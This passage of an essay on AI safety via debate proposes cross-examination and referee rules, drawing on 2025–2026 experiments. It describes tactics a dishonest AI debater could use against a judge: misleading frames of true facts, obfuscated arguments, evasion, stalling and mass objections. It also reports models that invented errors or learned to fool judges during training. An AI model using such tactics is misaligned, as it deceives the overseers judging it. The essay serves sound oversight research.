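The reply may explain an answer but not replace it. Suppose most copies say that the iceberg's displacement means only the ice, and the dishonest debater replies that it meant the ice and the air. The judge sees both definitions. The dishonest debater gains nothing by the change, because the first step of its argument is false under the new definition and the honest debater can attack it there.

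A debater should also have to put any contradiction to its opponent before telling the judge that the opponent has contradicted itself, as Rule 613(b) and Browne v Dunn would require for a witness. The copies have already answered by then, so the warning can't change their answers.

### Telling a correction from a dodge

A dishonest debater can also refuse to choose a meaning. Its copies might say that neither definition of displacement is right. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can then rephrase the question to meet the objection and, if the copies still won't answer, quote their replies to show that they are being evasive. But an honest debater that corrects a loaded question can look just as evasive.

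A debater that gives a corrective answer already has to name the claim it rejects. That isn't enough to prevent evasion, because a debater that wants to avoid a question can usually find a claim to reject. The test proposed here depends on what the debater does afterwards.

A debater that rejects a claim shouldn't be able to use it. Barnes and colleagues suggest a similar rule, that a debater that won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to use the claim to advance its argument. The honest debater loses nothing when it rejects the extra water, because its own argument doesn't involve any. A dishonest debater that says the iceberg has no definite displacement has to give up the step in which the displacement increases, so it has no reason to conclude that the water spills over.

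The referee should then let the questioner ask again without the rejected claim, and the debater should have to answer. "Where does the extra water go?" becomes "Is there any extra water?", and the honest debater answers no. In the iceberg debate, the new question could be "Which volume increases when the air escapes?" If the debater refuses again and can't name another false assumption, the referee should record the question as evaded and let the questioner quote the whole exchange.

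In the OpenAI exchange about ice of varying density, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, which could have been a reasonable request. Under this test, the honest debater would explain the word and repeat the question. A debater that had really been confused could then answer, so no one would have to guess why it had asked.

Sometimes a debater doesn't know the answer, so "I don't know" should count as a response. But the debater shouldn't be able to assert later what it said it didn't know, unless it explains what has changed. The referee also has to check that the new question leaves out the rejected claim. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could keep rewording a loaded question until its opponent appeared to be evading it.

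### Examiners who may only accept or challenge

Researchers who prove theorems about debate have mostly avoided these problems by not letting the examiner write its own questions. In one protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because Bob only identifies a step, he can't build a false claim into his question.

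Another of their protocols covers tasks that depend on human judgement, such as a review of research on caffeine and learning. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob can accept the estimate or stop the debate. If he stops it, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. In this protocol, the debaters question each other's copies only to get a random number between 0 and 1, which they use to make random choices that neither side can rig.

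*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge then needs to read very little. If a computation consists of about a million simple logical operations (2²⁰), the judge needs to read only 23 bits. Twenty identify the operation Bob disputes, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

Two papers from autumn 2026 also limit the examiner to narrow moves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) starts from the protocol in which Bob accepts an estimate or stops the debate, and adds one challenge, for small errors that lean in the same direction over many rounds. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them or picks one to debate next. Suppose a claim is true if most of the correct papers on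 a subject support it. If Alice counts 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and she loses for relying on such a fragile argument. If she counts two thirds of the papers as support and her conclusion is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from her supporting ones then has at least a one-in-four chance of being one she wrongly counted, so Bob can catch her without knowing in advance which they are.

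These examiners can't ask a loaded question, but the same restriction would cause problems in ordinary language. The proofs rely on steps with exact meanings. In the iceberg debate, Bob could challenge the claim that the displacement increases, and Alice could defend it by saying that she meant the ice. Without questions, Bob couldn't make her say what she meant before he chose which step to challenge. Banning questions would therefore bring back the ambiguity that cross-examination was meant to remove.

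The stated claim can also contain a hidden premise. If Alice writes, "The rise comes from the water that fills the bubble," Bob may seem to grant the rise whether he accepts or challenges the claim, as he would if he answered a loaded question. In ordinary-language debates, a challenge should cover both what a claim asserts and what it presupposes, and the judge should reject the claim if either is false. This rule still wouldn't control which true claims a debater presents or how it frames them. Holland and colleagues show that this freedom can remain even when reporting is accurate.

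Finally, an examiner that can only respond to stated claims can't challenge its opponent's omissions. A dishonest debater may never mention the weight of the ice. The honest debater can partly solve this by stating, "The floating cube displaces its own weight of water," and requiring its opponent to accept or challenge that claim. This works much like a leading question, except that the honest debater makes the claim openly.

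Questions about meaning are harder to replace. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) suggest a way to keep them in a related setting, where a person decides whether to accept a single model's claim. The person may ask for clarification to decide what to check next, but only a passed check counts as evidence for the claim. In an AI debate, debaters could likewise ask copies, who could always answer "neither", what a phrase meant, and then accept or challenge the clarified claim. A copy's answer would settle what its debater had claimed, but it wouldn't count as evidence that the claim was true.

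## Misleading frames built from true statements

A debater can answer every question consistently, say nothing false and still lead the judge to the wrong answer, because it also chooses the frame, which is how the problem is divided into parts and how those parts are described. A judge can't detect a misleading frame by applying rules about single questions, because each question may be fair.

### The ice above the water

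Take the same ice cube, with 80 cubic centimetres of ice and 20 of air, and suppose the bubble is entirely below the surface. The dishonest debater, who says that the level rises, proposes to settle the matter by working out how much ice is outside the water now and will end up in it. It makes four claims:

1. There are 26.4 cubic centimetres of ice above the surface.
2. That ice displaces no water.
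3. When it melts, it becomes about 24.3 cubic centimetres of water, which runs down into the glass.
4. Pouring 24.3 cubic centimetres of water into a glass raises the level.

All four statements are true, but they leave out the part of the cube below the surface. That part takes up 73.6 cubic centimetres, of which 53.6 are ice and 20 are air. The ice there melts into only about 49.3 cubic centimetres of water and the air escapes, which frees 24.3 cubic centimetres. The water from the ice above the surface fills exactly that space, so the level stays the same.

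The dishonest debater can turn each claim into a question, such as "Does the ice above the surface displace any water?" The question presupposes that some ice is above the surface, which is true. The honest debater has to answer no, and ten copies of it would give the same answer. It can't give a corrective answer, because that would have to name a false claim, and the question contains none. After four such questions, the debate judge has a list of facts that both sides accept and that all seem to suggest that the water level will rise.

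A referee can find a question's presupposition by checking what every direct answer entails, but a frame belongs to a whole argument rather than a single question. This one misleads by leaving something out. The only false claim is that the four facts settle the matter, and the dishonest debater can leave the judge to assume that. Dividing the cube at the waterline isn't a mistake in itself, since anyone who adds up both parts gets the right answer.

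Barnes and colleagues often saw this in their debates at OpenAI. The dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater had built a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it than when the roles were reversed. The researchers give no counts to support this impression, but it is plausible because an attack usually has to use the opponent's terms. An honest debater who replies that space opens up below the surface as the cube melts is still discussing the waterline. If it framed the problem itself, it would compare the weight of the cube with the weight of the water it becomes, without mentioning the waterline.

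### What courts can do

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in Indiana University's *Rule 403*, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's probative value. Probative value is how much the evidence helps to prove something that matters in the case. The same test applies to the dangers of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, undue delay, wasted time and needless repetition of other evidence.

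The balance favours letting evidence in. If a photograph would mislead the jurors as much as it would inform them, or only slightly more, the judge can't exclude it under the rule. vLex's *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* notes that even when the danger is substantially greater, the judge may exclude the evidence but doesn't have to. North Carolina has a similar rule, and UNC School of Government's *703.2 Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* advises judges there to consider a milder remedy first, such as telling the jurors what they may use the evidence for.

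Rule 403 would do little to stop the argument about the ice above the water. Under the rule, a judge weighs individual pieces of evidence, and each of the four claims is accurate and relevant. The claims mislead because half of the sum is missing, so a referee would have to know about that half to notice the danger. Excluding one of the claims could also hurt the honest debater, who might need it to complete the sum.

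Judges also restrict opening statements. Lawyers may outline the evidence to come but not argue about what it proves, and judges routinely tell jurors that opening statements aren't evidence. Lawyers can still choose where the story begins. In a case about a pedestrian hit by a car, the driver's lawyer might begin with the pedestrian leaving a bar at midnight, and the pedestrian's lawyer with the driver setting off twenty minutes late. If witnesses will testify to both facts, neither lawyer has much to object to.

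Courts mostly deal with one-sided stories by letting the other side tell its own. *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) shows how strongly they protect each side's ability to do so. According to Lempert's *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda*, the charges against Johnny Lynn Old Chief included assault with a dangerous weapon and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. Old Chief offered to admit that he had an earlier conviction so that the jury wouldn't learn what it was for. The Supreme Court held that the admission should have been enough, because it proved everything the prosecution needed to prove about the conviction. But the Court treated this as a narrow exception for a defendant's legal status. According to the summary of the decision on FindLaw, a defendant generally can't keep the prosecution's evidence out by conceding what it would prove.

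A dishonest debater could try the same move. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater that concedes an objection avoids another round about it. It could concede that a floating cube displaces its own weight of water, and the judge would never hear why that matters. A right like the prosecution's would let the honest debater explain displacement anyway. It is less certain how much a full explanation helps the people who decide. The Court relied on its own view of how jurors think, and Lempert uses the decision to suggest research on real jurors.

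### Two cases at once

Barnes and colleagues also gave each side its own case. In each round, both debaters support their answers with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, without seeing what the other is writing. Then each writes objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. Barnes and colleagues wanted to remove any advantage from speaking first or last. They also worried that building a case and attacking one might not be equally easy, a concern familiar from competitive debating.

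In the ice cube debate, the honest debater would write "The cube displaces 73.6 cubic centimetres of water and melts into 73.6" at the same time as its opponent wrote about the ice above the surface. The judge would see both frames together, and neither debater would have to describe the problem in the other's terms.

The honest debater still has to answer its opponent's case, and the structure of the debate made this difficult. Each new round concerned a single claim from the previous one, which works well when one of the claims is false but leaves the honest debater with nothing to pick when all of them are true. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a solution called meta-debate, which adds a question to every argument: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can choose this question for the next round and argue that the four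 claims don't support a rise, because the melting ice and escaping air below the surface free as much space as the water from above fills.

The honest debater also needs a way to get that question chosen. In the later version of the rules, a debater can give up a small part of its score to decide where the debate goes next. If both are willing to do this, one of them gets the choice at random. Losing points discourages a dishonest debater from repeatedly steering the debate back to the same harmless claim.

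Arguing over which answer is better moves the judge back towards comparing two whole arguments, which Barnes and colleagues had hoped to avoid. They thought a judge unfamiliar with the subject would do better with one very small claim. Meta-debate can still narrow the dispute, since the next round will also consist of short claims, and the judge can check a claim like "the melting ice and escaping air free 24.3 cubic centimetres". But the honest debater has to know what its opponent has left out or got wrong.

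### When nobody can find the flaw

Sometimes the honest debater can't tell which step of an argument is wrong. In one practice debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the water from one pipe would go further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference between the pipes would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but couldn't find the faulty step when playing the honest side.

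Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are flawed, and neither debater knows which ones.

Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F, with an argument whose flaw is hard to locate. It picks another claim, A, that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things: A is true, and if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these is false. It's the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because F is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack.

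The debater can then split each assertion in a similar way. To defend any claim P, it picks a new uncertain claim B and asserts "if B, then P" and "if not B, then P". If P is true, both assertions are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument for a false claim has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. After twenty rounds, the argument has more than a million steps.

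Barnes and Christiano also give an example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is hard to factor. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors, and cites a mathematical test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always say which, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. They are more worried about physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying and saw no obvious way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

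Honest arguments can be long too. In one written example, about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument. If the judge is 99% sure of each of 30 claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 74% (0.99³⁰). A dishonest debater can use this to argue that the honest argument probably contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears the same complaint about both arguments, and any step it checks will be right in the honest argument and almost certainly right in the dishonest one.

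An obfuscated argument is an especially damaging kind of frame because it divides the problem so that the honest debater's knowledge is useless. Barnes knew a good reason why the pipes should behave alike, but that reason didn't help find the error in the argument from Bernoulli's principle. A reader of *Debate update* suggested debating whether an argument is suspicious in this way. The reply was that an expert's reasons may amount to a feeling, built up over many problems, that one approach will get messy and another won't. Such a feeling is hard to defend to a layperson step by step.

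Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can settle only the problems in a class called MA, where one party writes out a complete proof and the judge checks it using random numbers. Later protocols have reduced the problem mainly by requiring robust arguments, as when Alice in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* loses for relying on 50 papers out of 99.

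### Experiments from 2026

No experiment appears to have compared debates in which each side has its own frame with debates in which only one does. Four 2026 studies provide indirect evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical devices sway human judges. Carro and colleagues compared human judges with weaker models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate as a reward signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models with it. The debaters in these studies didn't question each other, so the debate results all come from debates without question rules.

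| Study | Month | Task | Debate judge | Does each side present its own case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | October | Detective stories | People | Yes, in turn |
| Carro and colleagues | October | Claims about science and technology | People and models | Yes, at the same time |
| Elasky and colleagues | May | Programming problems and grid puzzles | Weaker models | No, a critic responds to one answer |
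| Kenton and colleagues | August | Mathematics problems | A weaker model | No, a critic responds to one solution |

### Two accounts of the same crime

Liu and colleagues had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debate had six turns, in which both sides described the scene, then argued, then rebutted. The debaters were told to keep to the facts of the story. In the opening turns, each side presented facts that favoured it, without interpreting them or accusing anyone.

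The openings are a clear case of framing with true statements, but the study can't measure their effect because they were the same in every version of a story's debate. The researchers varied the later turns by having one side use one of four devices: building on early information so that it dominated (anchoring), writing at greater length, using jargon, or committing logical fallacies. The side that used the device was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

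The 8.6 points are probably more than a typical attempt would achieve. The researchers first tried each debate on six language models and showed it to people only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. But training would also lead a debater to keep whatever worked, so a selected sample may be more relevant to AI debate than an unselected one.

People picked the right suspect 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could mean that people favor the first frame they hear, or only that the second pair of stories was harder. Running every story in both orders would have separated the two explanations.

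Noticing the device may have helped people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people were asked to identify the side only after giving their verdict, and they may be quicker to call a side biased once they have decided against it. Only 30% identified the right side, so a debate protocol shouldn't rely on judges to notice the device.

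Carro and colleagues came closer to what Barnes and colleagues recommend. Their debaters wrote at the same time, and each had to follow one line of reasoning throughout. In a debate about 1970s American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, one side's argument assumed that supersonic airliners had existed and the other's assumed that they never had. The study involved 507 people in five set-ups, and about half the people began with the wrong general belief about the topic.

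Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where the judge got only one side's frame, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This fits the idea that a second frame helps, but the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished only nine points higher, so its improvement is much more impressive than the final difference. A separate group read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim with 58.4% accuracy, which was not reliably better than guessing. It's therefore unclear whether people adopted the better frame or just learned the answer to one question.

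Some model judges kept to the frame they had before the debate. The researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief, it went from 91.4% to 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also instructed the models to answer from the assigned point of view, so some of this resistance to changing answers may have come from following instructions.

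Using several judges helped only under some conditions. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to be misled by the same frame, so a panel of them offers little protection.

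### One answer and a critic

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model solved a problem and defended its answer. Another copy of the same model then acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers tested five pairs of strong and weak models on 976 programming problems or 120 grid puzzles. They scored the judge by averaging its F1 for correct and incorrect answers. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

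Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what it was told. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

The grid puzzles require a solver to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Most of the judges' errors on them came from "inheriting the proposer's frame", whereas errors on programming problems mostly came from taking shortcuts. A judge that accepts the wrong rule can confirm that every square follows it and still accept a wrong answer. The critic had to assess the answer but didn't have to offer its own. Requiring it to state its own rule might reduce these errors, but nobody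 has tested this.

In the three pairs where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged at least 94% of the time. If the same is true of other debates, a debater should present its frame in its opening statement, because one introduced later may not affect the verdict.

Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. But when they stopped the judge from reasoning at length, letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism kept the verdicts accurate for longer during training. Weaker judges may therefore benefit more from a rebuttal. Debate raised peak accuracy modestly, from 72.6% when training relied on the judge alone to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the true answers. The greater benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, whereas without Bob it fell as Alice learned to fool the judge.

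In another experiment, Alice was told to give a wrong final answer, and in some runs Bob was told to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. At first Alice obeyed, sometimes mentioning the instruction in front of the judge. As training went on, Alice began to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Bob did not improve in the same way. With the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them, though Alice's accuracy hardly suffered.

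This is encouraging for models that merely have bad instructions. But Alice was free to switch to the right answer, whereas a debater that has to defend a wrong answer may have its best chance of winning with a misleading frame. The researchers describe the experiment as a mild test and leave models that have learned to deceive for later work.

### A frame for each side

The proposal for AI debate would guarantee each debater its own frame. Each debater would write an account of the problem before seeing the other's case, with the same length limit, and the debate judge would receive both accounts together. Since the judge must read one first, the operators should randomize the order. An opponent's concessions would not shorten a debater's account. After both accounts are submitted, either debater could make the next exchange about which answer is better, given everything said so far.

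Simply telling debaters to frame the problem fairly would probably achieve little. In their standard instructions, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding meant losing points.

The referee shouldn't have the power to refuse a frame. It could identify a misleading frame only if it knew what was missing, and mistakenly refusing an honest debater's frame would do far more damage than refusing a fair question. Dishonest debaters would also object to good frames. In the ice cube debate, one could complain that comparing weights ignores the ice above the surface, which is true but irrelevant. The honest debater should instead explain why it is irrelevant, by showing that the melting ice and escaping air below the surface free exactly as much space as the meltwater from the ice above fills.

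The right to present a frame doesn't give an honest debater that explanation. A debater that knows the answer but can't explain it in terms the judge understands will gain little from the space to try, and an opponent with an obfuscated argument has the same right. Rhetoric may also sway the judge, as the four devices together swayed people in the detective stories. A length limit rules out one of those devices, but rules about who may speak, and when, won't make the judge choose the better frame.

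## The rules combined in one debate protocol

The rules proposed in the earlier sections can be combined into one procedure, which is also a proposal. A referee rules on questions but never votes on who won. It should be a separate model from the debate judge, and its training should reward rulings that human checkers agree with, regardless of which debater the rulings help. The referee reads the whole transcript and anything the debaters submit to it. The debate judge reads none of the arguments about questions.

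Suppose the dishonest debater, who says the water level rises, wants to ask how much of the rise comes from the water that fills the bubble.

| Step | What happens | In the ice cube debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Each debater explains the problem before seeing the other's explanation | The honest debater compares the weight of the cube with the weight of the water it becomes |
| Lodging | The questioner sends the referee its question, with grounds for anything the record doesn't support | "How much of the rise comes from the water that fills the bubble?" The only ground is the questioner's own account |
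| Listing | The referee writes out the presuppositions as plain statements | "The water level rises." "Water fills the bubble." |
| Response | The opponent concedes each statement or objects to it | The honest debater concedes that water fills the bubble and objects that the level doesn't rise |
| Ruling | The referee allows the question, returns it for rewording or refuses it | The referee returns it, because a debater's own assertion can't establish a rise |
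| Rewording | The questioner may try once more | "Does the water level rise?" |
| Answers | Copies of the opponent answer, and the current opponent may add one reply | All ten copies say no, and the reply gives the sum for the cube's weight |
| Publication | The software sends the debate judge the final question, the grouped answers and the reply | The debate judge reads a plain question and a reasoned denial |

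If the referee noticed the presupposition only three turns later, the operators would delete the exchange or replay it for a fresh judge.

The referee should rule only on presuppositions that the opponent disputes, because models do badly when they have to check every assumption themselves. Without an objection, the referee should act only on faults it can check against the transcript, such as a misquotation or a hypothetical answer quoted without its assumption. An honest debater that would have overlooked a false assumption still gets some protection, since it has to respond to each statement on the list.

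### How well a model would referee

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares methods for making language models catch false presuppositions. One test question asks what year Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false presuppositions did worse on questions whose presuppositions were true, because the models began to "correct" them.

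To find the cause, the researchers gave models the presuppositions and asked only whether each was true. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for a set of questions about cancer and a set built from a database of facts.

| Model and evidence | Cancer: false ones rejected | Cancer: true ones accepted | Database: false ones rejected | Database: true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
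| Gemini-3-Flash, no evidence | 93 | 33 | 92 | 74 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, web search | 96 | 31 | 94 | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B, four passages | 94 | 42 | 95 | 44 |
| OLMo-3-7B, no evidence | 100 | 17 | 96 | 15 |

A checker that rejected everything would score 100 on the false presuppositions and 0 on the true ones, and OLMo's scores are close to that. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reject whatever they can't verify. When Gemini reasoned at length, it accepted fewer true presuppositions in all eight comparisons, by up to 15 percentage points. Stronger existing models may do better.

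A referee's errors also compound within a question. If a referee accepts 76% of true presuppositions and its mistakes are independent, a sound question with three presuppositions has a 44% chance of passing (0.76³). Most presuppositions are as harmless as "the glass contains water", so letting the opponent concede them removes most of the chances for error.

Under the record rule, the referee only has to check whether the record supports a statement, and it can do this much better if it can read the record. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three model judges on finding unsupported claims in text, with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone, was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Guessing would score 50%. Using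 a judge that cost over ten times as much didn't make up for leaving the source out.

The referee may not need the entire record for each ruling. In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Making the judge cite a numbered sentence for each complaint cut false alarms by about 14%. A much smaller model, which checks only whether one statement follows from another, was also tested. It found errors in answers as well as the language model did and raised a quarter fewer false alarms, but it was little better than chance on summaries that paraphrased their source. A small model could therefore check exact quotations and concessions, leaving paraphrases to a larger one.

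Sometimes the record contains evidence on both sides, and the right ruling is that the matter is in dispute. Models often pick a side instead. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four recent models evidence on 150 claims labeled in a fact-checking dataset as having conflicting evidence. Even when the prompt included a detailed description of the "conflicting" verdict, an instruction not to pick a side in such cases, and three worked examples, the models picked a side on between 21% and 48% of the claims. With a neutral description of the options, they did so on 59% to 64%. Xu didn't have people confirm the dataset's labels, so some of these verdicts may have been defensible.

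The models often seem to detect the conflict anyway. When Xu asked two of them in a fresh context whether the evidence had two sides, they answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked one side. This suggests having the referee answer two separate questions, "Does anything in the record support this statement?" and "Does anything in the record count against it?", instead of choosing a ruling directly. A simple program would allow the debater's question only if the first answer was yes and the second was no. Otherwise it would return the question for rewording, even if the referee couldn't tell, since nearly every loaded question has an open version.

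*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives some evidence of how a model behaves when it presides over questioning. Models played every role in its simulated criminal trials. Three legal experts compared the records of 20 simulated trials with those of the real trials, without being told which was which. On controlling the legality of cross-examination, they preferred the model judge in 11 cases and the human judge in 3, and called the other 6 a draw. This was the model judge's lowest score on any measure of its conduct at a particular stage of the trial.

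That result probably makes the model look better than it is, because the experts were reading, and fluent text reads better than transcribed speech. The researchers criticize one simulated trial in which the prosecutor asked the defendant leading questions and the judge neglected basic rules of procedure. Nobody had trained the simulated prosecutor to get bad questions past the judge, but training might teach a dishonest debater to do so.

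### When most strikes are wrong

A referee that judges most questions correctly can still be wrong about most of the questions it strikes. Suppose debaters ask 200 questions, 20 of them loaded, and the referee checks them all. If it strikes 80% of the loaded questions and 15% of the rest, it strikes 16 loaded questions and 27 that are not loaded. It judges 169 of the 200 questions correctly, but 27 of its 43 strikes are mistakes.

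| | Struck | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 27 | 153 | 180 |
| Total | 43 | 157 | 200 |

The referee is right about 169 of the 200 questions, but only 16 of its 43 strikes (37%) are right. It does protect the debate judge, since loaded questions fall from 10% of those asked to 2.5% of those allowed. This is worth the loss of 27 sound questions if a loaded question does more than about 1.7 times as much harm (27/16) as losing a sound one. A wrong strike does little harm if the questioner only has to reword the question.

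Real referees could do much worse. Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 13% of 100 questions that people had put to chatbots. At that rate, 26 of 200 questions would be loaded. If each question had one presupposition to check, and Gemini with web search performed as it did on the database questions, it would strike about 24 of the loaded questions and 41 of the 174 sound ones. If it performed as it did on the cancer questions, it would strike about 25 loaded questions and 120 sound ones.

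If the referee rules only on questions that draw an objection, a larger share of its strikes will be correct. Suppose opponents object to 18 of the 20 loaded questions in the first example and to 30 of the 180 sound ones. With the same error rates, the referee makes about 14 correct strikes and 4 or 5 wrong ones. The drawback is that about six loaded questions reach the debate judge instead of four. The calculation is optimistic because debaters will tend to contest the questions that are hardest to rule on, which would raise the error rates.

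Adding a second referee might help less than it seems. If two referees had to agree on each strike and made independent mistakes, the 27 wrong strikes would fall to about 4, and the 16 right ones to about 13. But two copies of a model often make the same mistakes. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no way of combining model judges improved their accuracy significantly.

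If the rules work and debaters ask fewer loaded questions, a smaller share of the referee's strikes will be correct, even if it judges each kind of question as well as before. If only 4 questions in 200 are loaded, the referee in the first example makes about 3 correct strikes and 29 wrong ones. Developers should therefore track how often it strikes loaded questions and how often it strikes sound ones, as well as the share of its strikes that are correct.

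### What a failed objection should cost

The benefit of waiting for objections disappears if a dishonest debater objects to everything, so failed objections need a penalty. Suppose a debater gains 1 point for a successful objection and loses 2 for a failed one, and the chance of success is p. Objecting raises the debater's expected score only when p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3.

This works well with the referee from the first example. An objection to a loaded question succeeds 80% of the time and gains 0.4 points on average, while an objection to a sound question succeeds 15% of the time and loses 1.55 points on average.

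The right penalty for a failed objection depends on the referee. If good objections succeed with probability h and groundless ones with probability f, the penalty has to be more than f/(1 − f), or debaters will gain by objecting to everything. It also has to be less than h/(1 − h), or an honest debater will learn not to object to loaded questions. For the referee above, any penalty between about 0.2 and 4 would work. On a harder subject where the referee upheld only 60% of good objections, the upper limit would be 1.5, so a penalty of 2 would deter the honest debater from objecting. A referee as suspicious as Gemini was about cancer would uphold 69% of groundless objections. The lower limit would then be about 2.2, so a penalty of 2 wouldn't prevent mass objections.

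Developers would therefore have to measure the referee's error rates on each subject before setting the penalty, and keep the gain from objecting small. If blocking a decisive question were worth 5 points to a dishonest debater, an objection would raise the debater's expected score whenever its chance of success was above 2/7, or about 29%. Sending questions back for rewording reduces the gain, since the objector then blocks only a particular wording.

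### How a dishonest debater could exploit the rules

Even with a penalty for failed objections, a dishonest debater could make many vague objections in the hope that the referee would uphold a few. Requiring evidence would make this harder. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a similar filter in a system that predicts court judgments.

The simulated defendant in that system may object to a draft judgment, but the objection counts only if the text of the case supports it. An AI debate couldn't require this, because an honest debater may know that a claim is false without having anything in the record to cite. It could instead impose the full penalty for a failed objection without a citation and a smaller one for a failed objection with a relevant citation. However, honest debaters would then be penalized most for failed objections on obscure subjects,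 where they are least likely to have a source.

A dishonest debater could also object to a question by denying a true premise, such as the premise that floating ice displaces water. The referee can ask copies of that debater from before the objection, "Does floating ice displace any water?" If most of them say yes, the objection fails, and the referee doesn't need to know any physics. If they say no, the honest debater can show the debate judge that answer and attack it.

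This check adds an exchange for each denied premise. Four denials could add up to 1,600 characters (four questions and four answers of up to 200 characters each), or a little over a minute of reading. The check could also be unfair to an honest debater that had found a mistake in its earlier view, so the objector should be able to explain why it now disagrees with its copies.

Stalling is another danger. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might delay or confuse a debate to force a draw. Under these rules, it could keep asking what words mean or keep submitting muddled questions for the referee to return. To limit this, the protocol should allow only one request for clarification and one rewording per question. If a debater doesn't respond to a listed presupposition, the referee should treat it as conceded for that question only. When the turns run out, the debate judge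 has to choose a winner. The drawback is that an honest debater that is still confused after one explanation has to answer anyway, although it can use a corrective answer to say what it thinks the question assumes.

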